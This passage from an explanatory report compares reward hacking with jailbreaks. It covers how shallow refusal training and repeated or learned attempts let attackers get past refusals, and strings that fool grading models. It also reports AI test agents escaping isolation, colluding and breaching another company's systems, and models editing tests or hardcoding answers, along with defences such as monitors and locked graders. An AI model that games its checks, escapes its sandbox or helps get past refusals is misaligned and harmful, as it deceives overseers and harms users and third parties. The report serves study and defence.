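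Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) add a mathematical explanation in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. When imitation training raises the score of a token that already has probability q, the push is proportional to 1 − q. If the base model gives the first token of a refusal a probability of 0.01, this factor is 0.99. If it gives a later token 0.98, because the refusal is already under way, the factor is 0.02. Most of the learning therefore happens at the start of the refusal. In the Llama models they measured, later tokens had probabilities nearer 0.5, so the real effect is milder than in the idealised proof.

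Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, also attribute shallow refusal to a training signal that weakens later in the response, but they think it weakens because of how tokens depend on one another. They gave models extra training where the base model's preferences had survived, which cut attack success by 48–98% in Llama and Qwen models. On either account, shallow refusal results from the usual training methods, which developers can change.

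#### What deeper training changed

Qi and colleagues tried to fix this in Llama 2 by training it on 256 artificial examples in which a harmful answer to a harmful request breaks off and turns into a refusal. In half of the training cases the refusal came immediately, and in the other half it came after 1 to 100 tokens of harmful text. They mixed in ordinary requests to preserve the model's usefulness, and its win rate on a standard comparison fell only slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%.

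| Attack on Llama 2 | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Computer-optimised text added to the prompt | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Repeated sampling with varied settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The largest gains were against supplied openings, which closely resemble the new training examples. The success rate of the attack that works through the prompt only halved on one set of requests, but fell from 65.6% to 19.0% on another. The depth of refusal training seems to be only part of the problem with jailbreaks.

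Deeper training also has limits. Zhang and colleagues supplied harmful openings of up to thousands of tokens and argued that deeper training "merely pushes the failure point deeper". After 500 tokens of harmful text, the ordinary Gemma 2 model refused to continue at most 1.3% of the time. A version with deeper training refused far more often, but still only 47–61% of the time. Lyu and colleagues showed that a short harmful passage can redirect a model even after a long refusal. They argue that a model must be able to break off a harmful continuation wherever it begins.

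More recent training methods spread the effect more widely. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trained models in stages, which suppressed unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens about 2.7 times as strongly as standard training did. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trained a model to assess the request before answering, and most of the change appeared around the model's decision instead of in its opening words. A model trained this way isn't shallow in Qi and colleagues' sense, so their 2024 measurements don't necessarily apply to newer systems.

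Studies of model internals have also found refusal concentrated in a few places. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) cites work that traced it to 50 attention heads (components that move information between tokens) in Llama models, and other work in which 5% of neurons accounted for over 90% of the effect. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cautions against concluding that safety is a thin filter on an unchanged model, because the evidence comes from selected models and attacks, and finding where some refusals arise does not show that all safe behaviour works the same way.

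### The attacker's problem as a search

All these weaknesses give the attacker something to look for. Let H be the set of responses that would fulfil the original harmful request, P. For any prompt x, the chance of getting one of them is

p(x) = the sum of π(y | x) over all responses y in H.

The attacker holds π fixed and searches for the prompt that makes p(x) as large as possible:

x* = argmax p(x), over all prompts x.

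Mao, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *From LLMs to MLLMs to Agents*, write the problem in nearly this form, but with a single target output. A set of outputs is more realistic, because many different programs would encrypt a victim's files equally well. Any prompt x with a high enough p(x) is sufficient for the attacker, even if it isn't the best one, whereas the developer needs p(x) to be low for every prompt someone might find.

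Refusal training would have to hold on every prompt, and there are too many to test. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10²⁵⁰ possible prompts of 50 tokens. Nearly all are gibberish, but even the sensible ones are far too numerous to check. A low average success rate for attacks gives little protection. If one prompt in a million works half the time and the others never work, the average success rate is 0.00005%, but an attacker who finds the working prompt still has a 50% chance on each try.

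The attacker's search method depends on what they can see. Someone with the model's weights can calculate which changes to a prompt would raise the probability of a chosen response. Qi and colleagues note that such methods usually aim for a compliant opening, which is easier to optimise for than a complete harmful answer. Someone using a commercial service sees only the responses, and has to use each refusal or partial answer to work out what to try next.

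Random search can also find prompts that are more likely to get past refusal training. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) generated 100,000 queries for each of several dangerous chemical and biological substances and estimated each query's chance of drawing out harmful information. Many queries that normally led to refusals had a small chance of success, often below 1%. The highest chance in a batch grew predictably with the size of the batch. When the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the highest chance among 90,000, they came within a factor of ten in 86% of cases. A test with a few hundred prompts can therefore find no failures and still contain evidence of later ones.

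### The arithmetic of trying again

Suppose the attacker has found a prompt that works only occasionally. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 1.4%, the chance that 50 attempts all fail is 0.986⁵⁰, or about 0.494. The attacker therefore has about a 51% chance of succeeding at least once.

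| Attempts | Chance of success if p = 1.4% | Chance of success if p = 0.14% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4% | 0.14% |
| 10 | 13% | 1.4% |
| 50 | 51% | 6.8% |
| 100 | 76% | 13% |
| 500 | 99.9% | 50% |

If each attempt independently succeeds with a small probability p, an attacker needs about 0.69/p attempts for an even chance of at least one success. If a developer makes each attempt ten times less likely to succeed, the attacker needs about ten times as many attempts. This helps if attempts take a lot of time or money, but software can send 500 prompts almost as easily as 50. For some requests, such as one for a working program, the attacker needs only one success, because earlier refusals don't make the program less useful.

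#### Why 50 real attempts are not 50 independent ones

The formula assumes that p is the same for every request. A published success rate is usually an average over many different requests, some much harder than others. Suppose attempts succeed 2.8% of the time on half of the requests and never on the other half. The average is still 1.4%, but the chance that at least one of 50 attempts at a randomly chosen request succeeds is only 38%, and more attempts can never raise it above 50%. Any variation between requests lowers the chance of success after repeated attempts, as long as the average for one attempt stays the same.

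Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found this pattern in data from jailbreak attempts on several leading models, using 159 harmful requests. Repeated attempts at any single request followed the formula. The average success rate over all requests rose much more slowly because a few were very resistant. Llama 3 8B was the exception, since every request eventually succeeded against it.

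Attempts can also share a wording. If one wording in ten works 14% of the time and the rest never work, the average is again 1.4%. But an attacker who picks one wording at random and sends it 50 times succeeds only about 10% of the time, because repeating a wording that never works doesn't help. An attacker who picks a new wording at random for each attempt again succeeds 51% of the time.

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, puts both effects into one formula. With N wordings and M answers to each,

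chance of success = average over requests of {1 − [average over wordings of (1 − p)ᴹ]ᴺ}.

Biroli fitted a model of this kind to five open models using up to 100 variations of each request, and it predicted success rates at 10,000 variations. Most of the variations were random noise added to the open model's numerical representation of the prompt, which is quite different from a person rephrasing a question. Biroli's model also doesn't account for attackers who learn from earlier answers.

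Measurements of commercial systems show the same slowdown, though the available figures are for prompt injection, where the same arithmetic applies. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a strong attack worked 4.7% of the time in one attempt, 33.6% in ten and 63% in a hundred. Independent attempts would have given about 38% in ten and 99% in a hundred, so the formula's estimate was fairly close at ten attempts but much too high at a hundred. VentureBeat reports that when the later Claude Opus 4.6 worked through a graphical interface without extra safeguards, the attack succeeded 17.8% of the time in one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. In a restricted coding environment, it failed in all 200 attempts, so p evidently depends on the setting as well as the model.

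#### Learning and account bans

An attacker who learns from the refusals has a better chance, because they can drop wordings that lead nowhere and develop those that get a partial answer. If the chance of success starts at 1.4% and rises by a tenth of a percentage point with each attempt, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is about 86%, compared with 51% if it stays at 1.4%. The attacker can then reuse or publish the prompt that worked, so the next person may not have to start from 1.4%.

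Some evidence suggests that knowledge helps this much in practice. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compared jailbreaks assembled by experts with random combinations of the same basic techniques. The experts' jailbreaks succeeded more often on average against every model, usually by the widest margin where the model was already weak. They mostly exploited the same weak points more effectively rather than uncovering new ones. FAR.AI, the research organisation behind the leaderboard, expresses the result as a cost to the attacker. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it reported that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks.

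Account bans push the other way, by limiting k. If a company closes an account after ten failed attempts, an attacker with one account and a 1.4% chance per attempt succeeds about 13% of the time. A company that detects failures less reliably still gains a good deal. If each failed attempt leads to a ban with probability b, the chance of succeeding before a ban is

p / (p + b − pb).

With p = 1.4% and b = 10%, this is about 12%, no matter how many times the attacker is willing to try. Five or six accounts would restore an even chance, and whatever the attacker learned on one account carries over to the next. How well a ban works therefore depends largely on how hard it is to open another account. If anyone can download a model's weights, there is no account to close, and only the attacker's time and computing power limit k.

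## What separates the two failures, and where the line blurs

An account ban works by cutting an attacker's search short. Nothing comparable protects the grader during training, because the developers run that search themselves and want it to continue for as long as the scores improve. Side by side, the two searches are

reward hacking: π* = argmax J_proxy(π), over policies π, with the grader fixed

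jailbreak: x* = argmax p(x), over prompts x, with π fixed

Here J_proxy(π) is again a policy's average proxy reward, and p(x) is the chance that prompt x gets the assistant to give the forbidden help. The assistant's policy appears in both lines but plays a different role in each. During training it produces the responses that expose the grader's weak spots, while after release users' prompts expose weak spots in the policy itself.

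Training also selects for behavior that raises the average score across tasks, while an attacker needs only one prompt that works. If test editing is possible on only one practice task in a thousand, it can raise the average score by at most 0.001, and training may never make it a habit.

| | Reward hacking | Jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what searches | The training algorithm | A user, often with the help of software |
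| What the search changes | The weights | The prompt |
| What stays fixed | The grader | The weights |
| What the search exploits | Errors in the grader | Gaps in the model's refusals |
| Does anyone mean harm? | Usually nobody | Usually the user |
| Who bears the harm | Any user whose task brings out the habit | Whoever the user turns the help against |
| How long it lasts | Until developers retrain or replace the model | One conversation, though others can reuse the prompt |
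| How it shows | Good scores and bad work on ordinary requests | Forbidden help after an unusual prompt, while the plain request still fails |

Several of these entries have exceptions. Security researchers jailbreak models in order to report the weakness, and a developer can correct a grader in the middle of training. The two failures differ more consistently in who they harm. When the assistant edits tests instead of fixing the code, the programmer who asked for the repair is left with a date function that still ignores leap years. A jailbreak gives the user what they wanted, such as a program that encrypts other people's files, and harms the owners of those files, who may never have used the assistant.

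### The case for a shared form

In both failures, a search finds the cases where a usually reliable learned judgment is wrong. Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, describe training itself in terms of attacks. They call the model being trained the main system, and any model that helps train or check it a helper. A reward model is an especially exposed helper because exploiting it is part of the main system's training objective. They think this explains why reward hacking is so common. The attacker may be just "a relatively stupid optimization process like SGD" (stochastic gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting a model's weights).

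Gleave and colleagues rate the risk of exploitation as high for reinforcement learning on a learned reward model and low to medium for imitation learning, where the model gains little by exploiting anything. The ratings are subjective, but the researchers had some evidence that strong systems have exploitable weaknesses. They had trained an opponent for KataGo, a Go program that plays better than any human, and it won 97% of its games. Training the opponent took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

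They worry more about weak helpers than about a weak main system, because a weak helper can spoil the main system's training, while a well-trained main system with exploitable gaps isn't necessarily dangerous. In this report's terms, they consider reward hacking a bigger concern than jailbreaks. That ranking is harder to defend now that models can break into real companies' computers, because anyone who gets past such a model's refusals can use it to do so.

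Economists have an older name for the general pattern. Goodhart's law holds, roughly, that a statistical measure stops being reliable once people use it for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four ways in which optimising a proxy can break its link with the goal:

- **Regressional:** The proxy equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for high scores also selects for lucky noise. If quality and noise are both normally distributed and vary equally, an answer that scores 4 points above average is on average only 2 points better.
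- **Extremal:** Optimisation reaches unusual cases where the old relationship no longer holds, as with the overlong answers that scored well with a reward model.
- **Causal:** Someone acts on the proxy without affecting the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a teacher who changes students' grades, which is very close to changing the expected answer in a test file.
- **Adversarial:** An agent with different goals breaks the link.

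Jailbreaks belong under the adversarial heading. In one of Manheim and Garrabrant's simple models, the proxy is the goal plus some other factor X, and the agent works on X. For the coding assistant, the proxy could be how innocent a request looks, and the goal could be how innocent it actually is. The user who invented the security course is then searching for requests with a large X, meaning requests that look much more innocent than they are.

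Regressional and extremal effects need only selection, so they can occur when nobody has a competing goal. The leap-year edit is harder to classify. It looks causal if the assistant is merely part of the developers' machinery, but adversarial if the assistant counts as an agent responding to an incentive, like the people in the (possibly apocryphal) story who bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a response to Garrabrant's earlier version of the scheme, argued that the adversarial category was too broad. It also objected that this category depends on agents while at least two of the others have statistical definitions, though its author later came to accept that difference.

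A failed training run offers more direct evidence. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes training a model with another language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, as judge. The judge compared each response with a reference answer and returned yes or no. During the run, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. The model had stopped solving problems and wrote only openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the judge kept marking as correct.

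The researchers then gave ten such strings, including a lone colon and a blank space, to a range of judges by hand. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and LLaMA3-70B-Instruct accepted "Thought process:" as a correct answer roughly 60–90% of the time. GPT-4o accepted bare punctuation in up to 35% of cases. On a set of questions from many subjects, no string fooled OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude 4 more than 4.1% of the time. The weakness first emerged through trial and error during training, but anyone could exploit it by typing one of these strings.

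To repair it, Zhao and colleagues trained two new judges on 160,000 ordinary examples plus the opening sentences of 20,000 solutions, each labelled as wrong. None of the ten test strings was among these sentences. The new judges rejected the strings almost every time, although the larger judge still accepted a few of them about 5% of the time on one set of questions. This kind of repair should help against both kinds of search, because both depend on the same error in the same judge.

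Still, submitting a colon to a judge is not a jailbreak, because the judge wasn't refusing anything. Not every jailbreak depends on a mistaken judgment, either. In the Llama and Qwen models described earlier, some prompts may suppress refusal even though the model still represents the request as harmful. Judging harm more accurately would not stop such prompts.

### Are jailbreaks failures of training too?

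The weights determine how the assistant responds to every prompt, so any gap in its refusals already existed when training ended. On this view, a jailbreak is a training failure that someone discovers later. Qi and colleagues noticed that shallow refusal fits the definition of reward hacking quite well. Developers want the assistant to refuse harmful requests in any wording, but they can score only the requests in the training set.

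But if the developers had a perfect grader, one that scored every response in training as they wished, the leap-year edit would score 0, and training would make it less likely. The grader would also correctly score every answer to a malware request in the training set, but it couldn't score an answer to the security-course version if that request wasn't in the set. The assistant edits tests because training rewarded test editing, whereas it helps with the disguised malware because refusal training didn't include that request.

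The distinction is less clear in real cases because training also rewards helpfulness, which may have pushed the assistant towards helping with the disguised request. Even a perfect grader wouldn't prevent all cheating by finished models. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* describes an experiment where a model learned to cheat even though its training outcomes were labelled perfectly. It also mentions speculation that sound rewards teach models to be persistent, and that this persistence carries over into cheating.

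The objection is therefore right that both failures have roots in training. It is less useful for choosing a repair, because correcting the score of a known response differs from finding prompts that nobody thought to include in training.

### Timing or an adversary?

Whether a failure happens during training or after release is a separate question from whether it involves an attacker, and all four combinations occur. Timing is still the most obvious dividing line, since reward hacking happens during training and jailbreaks happen after release. NIST uses the stage of a system's life as one of five ways to sort attacks, along with the type of system and the attacker's goals, access and knowledge. But its catalogue also covers attacks on training, such as data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the material a model learns from. It leaves out failures "outside the context of adversarial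 use", which by implication include the boat agent and the leap-year edit.

| | Nobody attacks | Somebody attacks |
|---|---|---|
| During training | Reward hacking | Data poisoning |
| After training | Selection of answers by a flawed reward model | Jailbreak |

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) divides risks mainly by who has bad intent. It defines misuse as a user intentionally instructing an AI system to cause harm against the developer's intent. In misalignment, the AI system knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend. In a mistake, the system causes harm without knowing it. Structural risks are harms from interactions among many people and systems where no single one is at fault.

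Malicious jailbreaks clearly count as misuse, but reward hacking has no single place in this scheme. The boat agent did not know that its makers wanted it to finish the race, so its circling looks more like a mistake. When a language model writes in its reasoning that it is bypassing the tests and then does so, that looks like misalignment. The same habit could move from mistake to misalignment during training, since EleutherAI found that exploits looked less accidental as they became more frequent. Shah and colleagues define knowing so broadly that it includes an "instinctive" bias, which blurs the boundary further. They also stress that the groups overlap, and they are concerned with harm severe enough to affect humanity as a whole, which is far more serious than a broken date function.

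Intent matters because it changes the defence. To prevent misuse, developers try to keep dangerous abilities away from people who would abuse them. To prevent harm from misalignment, they try to train the model better and also limit what it can do in case the training fails, as a company limits an employee it can't fully trust.

The presence of an adversary is also the better dividing line between reward hacking and jailbreaks, because it changes what a developer has to measure. Without an adversary, programmers can use the assistant's average hack rate on typical tasks to estimate roughly how often to expect bad work. An attacker, however, looks for the one prompt that works, which a low average can hide. An attacker can also try another wording when developers block the security-course one, whereas a habit of editing tests doesn't change in response to a new check unless the developers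 resume training.

Timing still helps developers find what to repair. A bad behavior in the weights affects every customer until developers change the weights or add a safeguard around the model to catch it. If the problem is in how software selects among the model's answers, retraining may be unnecessary.

### Exploiting a grader without training

Best-of-n sampling is such a case. Suppose the finished assistant writes n repairs for each bug, a reward model scores them, and the programmer sees only the one with the highest score. Suppose also that one repair in 100 is wrong but comes with a confident explanation that always gets the top score. The programmer then receives one of these bad repairs 1% of the time when n is 1, 9.6% when n is 10, and 63% when n is 100.

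The formula is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which also gives a persistent attacker's chance of success. Here, ordinary software makes the repeated attempts and selects the flawed one, even though everyone involved wants a working repair.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this with the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated the item's value. Similarly, the highest-scoring answer is often one that the reward model has overrated. The paper proves that, for a class of selection methods that includes best-of-n, the average true reward has at most one turning point as selection becomes stronger. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. When it rises and then falls, as in the familiar overoptimisation curve, there is one best value of n.

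Their remedy, HedgeTune, estimates the best setting from examples with both proxy and true scores. It can also tune a softer form of selection, which picks an answer at random but favours those with higher scores. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) also addresses the problem during sampling, without retraining or changing the reward model. Best-of-n exploitation therefore resembles reward hacking, except that it happens during sampling rather than training. Both come from an error in the grader and involve no attacker, but best-of-n exploitation can be fixed without changing the model's weights.

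Reward hacking can also happen within a conversation, without any change to the model's weights, which blurs the line further. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan and colleagues (2024) had one language model revise an essay in response to scores and comments from another. Each round added text to the conversation that the writing model could use. The evaluator's scores rose while the essays' quality, as judged by human preference, stalled or fell. The researchers call this in-context reward hacking and saw less of it with GPT-4 than with the weaker GPT-3.5.

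When a model repeatedly revises an essay to satisfy a flawed evaluator, the failure resembles a jailbreak in several ways. The model's weights stay fixed, the text in its context changes its behaviour, and starting a new conversation removes the accumulated feedback. But the evaluator's errors cause the failure, and it harms the user, who wants a better essay. Blocking suspicious users would not help, whereas a better evaluator or fewer rounds of revision might. For a developer choosing a defence, this case therefore belongs with reward hacking.

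### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which they had to find a hidden answer by exploiting a software weakness. They had fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products and were supposed to work in isolation, but they got out onto the internet, shared information with one another and compromised parts of both companies' systems. OpenAI says that "no human directed" these actions.

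Many of the tasks may have been impossible. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had answered correctly before the incident, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other came from this group. OpenAI names cheating as a primary driver of the breach, along with the agents' reluctance to give up.

Fortune (2026) reported soon afterwards that the agents were looking for answers to the test and may not have considered this cheating. A later study, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found instead that about 700 agents joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked, and that agents recognised the activity as out of scope and unethical. This account deserves more weight because OpenAI had given the investigators more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. On that evidence,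 the breach fits Google DeepMind's definition of misalignment better than its definition of a mistake.

The incident was clearly an attempt at task gaming. It was not a jailbreak, because no user wrote a prompt to get past a refusal or asked for access to Hugging Face. Whether it was also reward hacking in the training sense depends on its cause, and the evidence about the cause is suggestive. OpenAI found that similar cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and that training then reinforced it. The company concludes only that this may have contributed to the incident.

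The break-in didn't improve the agents' scores. Many already had the hidden answer by illegitimate means, but believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. The agents were trying to get around this check, which was in a published description of the test but not in OpenAI's version of the scorer.

The breach also had something in common with prompt injection. One agent hesitated over unauthorised access, then went ahead after another agent posted a message telling it to, so its behaviour changed because of new text in its context, with no change to its weights. No human attacker was involved, but Hugging Face faced hundreds of intruders that adapted to what they found. Whether there was an adversary therefore depends on whether the breach is viewed from OpenAI or from Hugging Face, so it is clearer to ask whose goal the behaviour served.

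### Diagnosing a failure seen in use

After the breach, METR called for outside investigators to have much more access. According to The Decoder, METR wants them to be able to run the models involved, reproduce the behaviour in similar situations and search the training data for similar incidents. Ideally, they could also remove parts of that data and study how the model changes. A developer can use the same methods on a smaller scale with the coding assistant.

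The easiest check is to repeat the task with an ordinary prompt. For the leap-year bug, the developer restores the original files, opens a new conversation and asks for a repair. If the assistant edits the test again, nobody had to trick it. A few repetitions may not be enough, though. If the assistant edits tests in 5% of attempts, the developer needs 59 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If the rate is 1%, they need 299.

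In the malware case, the developer asks openly for a program that encrypts other people's files and demands payment, and the assistant refuses. When the developer mentions the security course again and splits the request into separate steps, the assistant helps. That difference suggests a jailbreak, particularly if it persists over many attempts.

A change in wording can also suppress a behavior that training created. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with ChatGPT's usual system prompt and surrounding software. An ordinary prompt may not set off a trigger that somebody planted during training. The developer should therefore change one part of the prompt at a time and not treat a clean result as proof that the weights are sound.

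Next, the developer runs the same prompts on earlier checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. If test editing is almost absent before the coding practice and common afterwards, the practice is the most likely cause. The developer can then search the records of that practice for attempts that edited tests and scored 1. Even so, the assistant may only have become better at finding and changing files. For stronger evidence, the developer could repeat the practice from the same starting checkpoint with the test files locked, then check whether the finished model still edits tests when they are unlocked.

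In the malware case, the developer can test the disguised request on each checkpoint saved since refusal training. Checkpoints from before that training are not much use for comparison, because they might help even with the plain request. If every checkpoint since then helps with the disguised request, the training probably never covered it. If an earlier one reliably refused and a later one helps, some stage in between weakened the refusals. The user still jailbroke the model, but the developer also has a training problem to find.

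Finally, the developer asks whose goal the behaviour served. The programmer and the developer both wanted a correct count of the days. Changing the expected answer helped neither of them and only produced a passing score. The malware gave the user what they wanted, against the developer's wishes. If the assistant had sent the programmer's passwords to a stranger, it would have served a third party, which suggests an injection. If the programmer had written "make the tests pass, I don't care how", the assistant might simply have been obeying a badly worded request when it changed the answer.

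People outside the company that trained a model can usually check the prompt and the goal, but not the earlier checkpoints. Cursor's audit of Claude Opus 4.8 Max could therefore show that a jailbreak was an unlikely explanation for the copied fixes, but tracing them to a faulty reward would have required Anthropic's training records or earlier checkpoints.

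## Defences that act on training

A developer who has traced test editing to the coding practice can change the task or the grader before the assistant makes an attempt, limit how far training moves the policy, or decide after each attempt what the assistant should learn from it.

### Repairing the task and the grader

The leap-year exploit is easy to prevent. If the grader runs the tests from a clean copy that the assistant can't write to, changing the expected answer earns no reward. Khalifa and colleagues recommend such read-only checks and an automatic comparison of the files before and after each attempt. In *Countdown-Code*, every hack tampered with the check or the puzzle itself, so comparing the files was enough to catch it.

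Locking files doesn't stop the assistant from hardcoding answers, since it can still read the ones the tests expect. Hidden tests on other dates would catch this, but somebody has to write them, and a hidden test with a wrong expected answer penalises a correct solution.

The choice of inputs can also open a loophole. In *Omokage* (2026), a study of AI agents that write fast programs for graphics chips, one task was to find the shortest routes through a network. The randomly chosen distances included so many zeros that every shortest route had length zero. Four models exploited this and wrote programs that ran at 24 to 78 times the maximum speed the researchers had calculated. The researchers replaced the random distances with measured internet delays, repaired a second task in a similar way and ran all the agents again. Only one solution then beat the limit on either task, by calculating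 with less precision.

In *Omokage*, a further search of 67 solutions that the repaired grader had accepted found 56 reproducible bugs. Such a bug may be an honest mistake, but it also reveals an input that the grader doesn't check, where training could reward a shortcut. Skalse and colleagues' theorem suggests that developers are unlikely to close every such gap, so they usually fix the exploits they know about and keep looking for more.

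Graders also select the examples that a model imitates before reinforcement learning. In *Countdown-Code*, removing o4-mini's cheating solutions from those examples kept hacking near zero. It also gave the best honest performance of any defence Khalifa and colleagues tried, with about 78% of puzzles solved correctly. The filter has to check every example reliably, but only once, whereas a defence inside the training loop has to judge new attempts at every step.

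#### Rewording the task

Some cheating comes from conflicting instructions. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) describes coding tasks in which a test contradicted the written specification. Five of seven finished models cheated, in 88% of their attempts overall. When the researchers added one sentence stating whether the test or the specification should take priority, the models cheated in none of 280 attempts, even though nothing was locked. In 279 of those attempts, they left the test failing and reported the conflict.

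A plain ban on cheating works less well. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 finished models a set of cybersecurity tasks with increasingly strict warnings. Cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5% under the strictest warning, but four models cheated more when warned, and some cheating moved from web searches to probing the test's infrastructure. The clarifying sentence in the coding study probably worked better because it gave the models an acceptable way to leave the test failing, whereas the cybersecurity warnings discouraged cheating without making the tasks easier.

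Both studies tested models that had finished training. Khalifa and colleagues tried warnings during training, on the Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct model that had already imitated some cheating. Hacking fell below 20%, but the share of puzzles solved correctly also fell sharply, settling near 40% with the milder warning and dropping to zero with the stricter one.

### Limiting how far training goes

If the grader still has an unknown weakness, the developer can limit how much the model learns from it. A KL penalty subtracts β times the KL divergence from the reward, where β is a weight that the developer chooses. The policy that maximises this combined score has a known form:

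π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) × exp(reward of y / β)

Here ∝ means "is proportional to". A response that scores 1 therefore has its starting probability multiplied by exp(1/β) relative to a response that scores 0.

For example, an assistant might face a bug it can't fix honestly and start with a hack rate of 0.09%. With β = 0.2, the factor is about 148 and the best policy hacks about 12% of the time. With β = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000 and the best policy hacks 95% of the time. The developer can't easily know in advance which β is safe. A penalty strong enough to suppress the hack also suppresses an honest solution that starts out equally rare.

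The formula is more reassuring for bugs the assistant can already fix. Honest fixes and hacks both score 1, so training multiplies their probabilities by the same factor and their ratio stays the same. If the assistant initially fixes a bug 12% of the time and hacks 0.09% of the time, hacks stay below 1% of passing attempts for any β. But real training only approximates the formula, and a habit of hacking learned on hard bugs can spread to easy ones.

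How the penalty measures distance from the reference policy also matters. Laidlaw and colleagues, who proposed the looser definition of a hackable proxy, derived an alternative to the usual KL penalty. According to the talk *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, optimising with their penalty provably increases the true reward, and it worked better than the KL penalty in experiments. The proof assumes that the proxy correlates with the true reward under the reference policy.

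Stopping training early is simpler, but the developer has to know when to stop. Wu and Tang (2026), in *When Reward Hacking Rebounds*, trained two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on programming problems whose tests the models could overwrite. In roughly the first ten steps, both models often rewrote the tests, but the new tests were genuine, and the models' own solutions failed them. The models then mostly went back to honest attempts until about step 25. Those attempts rarely succeeded either, and the models returned to rewriting the tests, this time with code that only printed a success message.

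A developer who looked at the run around step 20 would have seen hacking declining and might have let the run continue. The pattern recurred in all five runs of each model. Wu and Tang traced the rebound to a shortage of honestly earned reward. When they limited how many correct solutions could count at each step, the rebound came sooner. When they used easier problems, hacking never rebounded in Phi-4-mini, although it still did in Llama-3.2-3B. Choosing tasks that the model can sometimes solve is therefore a partial defence.

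### Using several graders

Suppose an exploit fools one of three graders. If the reward is the average of their scores, the exploit earns a third of a point, which is still more than an honest failure earns. Using the lowest score instead gives the exploit nothing, but it also makes good work fail more often. If each grader independently rejects 5% of correct repairs, the three together reject about 14%.

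Extra graders help little when they make the same mistakes. Zhao and colleagues found that strings such as "Thought process:" fooled judges built on both Qwen and Llama models, so a panel of those two would often have accepted them too. A script that runs hidden tests and a language model that reads the code are more likely to make different mistakes.

Drawing one grader at random for each attempt takes less work than running them all. In *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, the economists Gans and Holden (2026) worked out when rare random audits are enough to deter cheating. The evidence must survive any attempt to hide it, the agent must not be able to learn the result of the draw before it acts, and the developer must be free to make the penalty larger than the reward at stake. The second condition is hard to meet with agents as capable as those that broke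 into Hugging Face to learn about a scorer.

All these measures are fixed before training starts. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) criticise most existing defences for this and propose looking for exploitation as it emerges during training.

### Catching hacks as they happen

When a monitor that inspects each attempt flags one, the developer can either apply a penalty, which lowers the attempt's score, or screen the attempt out, so that the model learns nothing from it. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2025) compared the two methods in *Steering RL Training*, using Qwen 3 4B, a small open model.

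The model trained on 992 medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a site with programming exercises, and was tested on 113 others. The grader checked each answer by calling a function named run_tests(). If the answer defined its own function with that name, it replaced the real one. The prompt included the function's name but not the fact that the model could replace it. An answer counted as a hack if it passed the model's version but failed the real tests.

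In this experiment, the model discovered the loophole in every run without a defence, and the hack rate in those runs rose from 0.09% to 79%, as described earlier. In another 14% of cases, the trained models solved the test problem correctly but still replaced the tests. Models trained on the same problems with the loophole closed hacked about 0% of the time.

The researchers tried penalties and screening with four kinds of monitor, running each combination three times:

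- **Ground truth** used the real tests to label every attempt correctly, which a developer facing an unknown exploit couldn't do.
- **Degraded ground truth** took those labels and made some of them wrong on purpose, for example 10% or 30%.
- **A linear probe**, a simple classifier, read the network's internal activity.
- **A language model judge**, Claude Haiku 4.5, read the answers.

| Monitor | With a penalty | With screening |
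|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | About 0% hacking | 0.9% hacking |
| Degraded ground truth | Less hacking than with screening, but at 90% accuracy one run broke out and the average was 15% | More hacking, with less harm to learning |
| Linear probe | 0% hacking | One of three runs learned to hack |
| Language model judge | Some protection, with a clear loss of coding ability | Two of three runs learned to hack |

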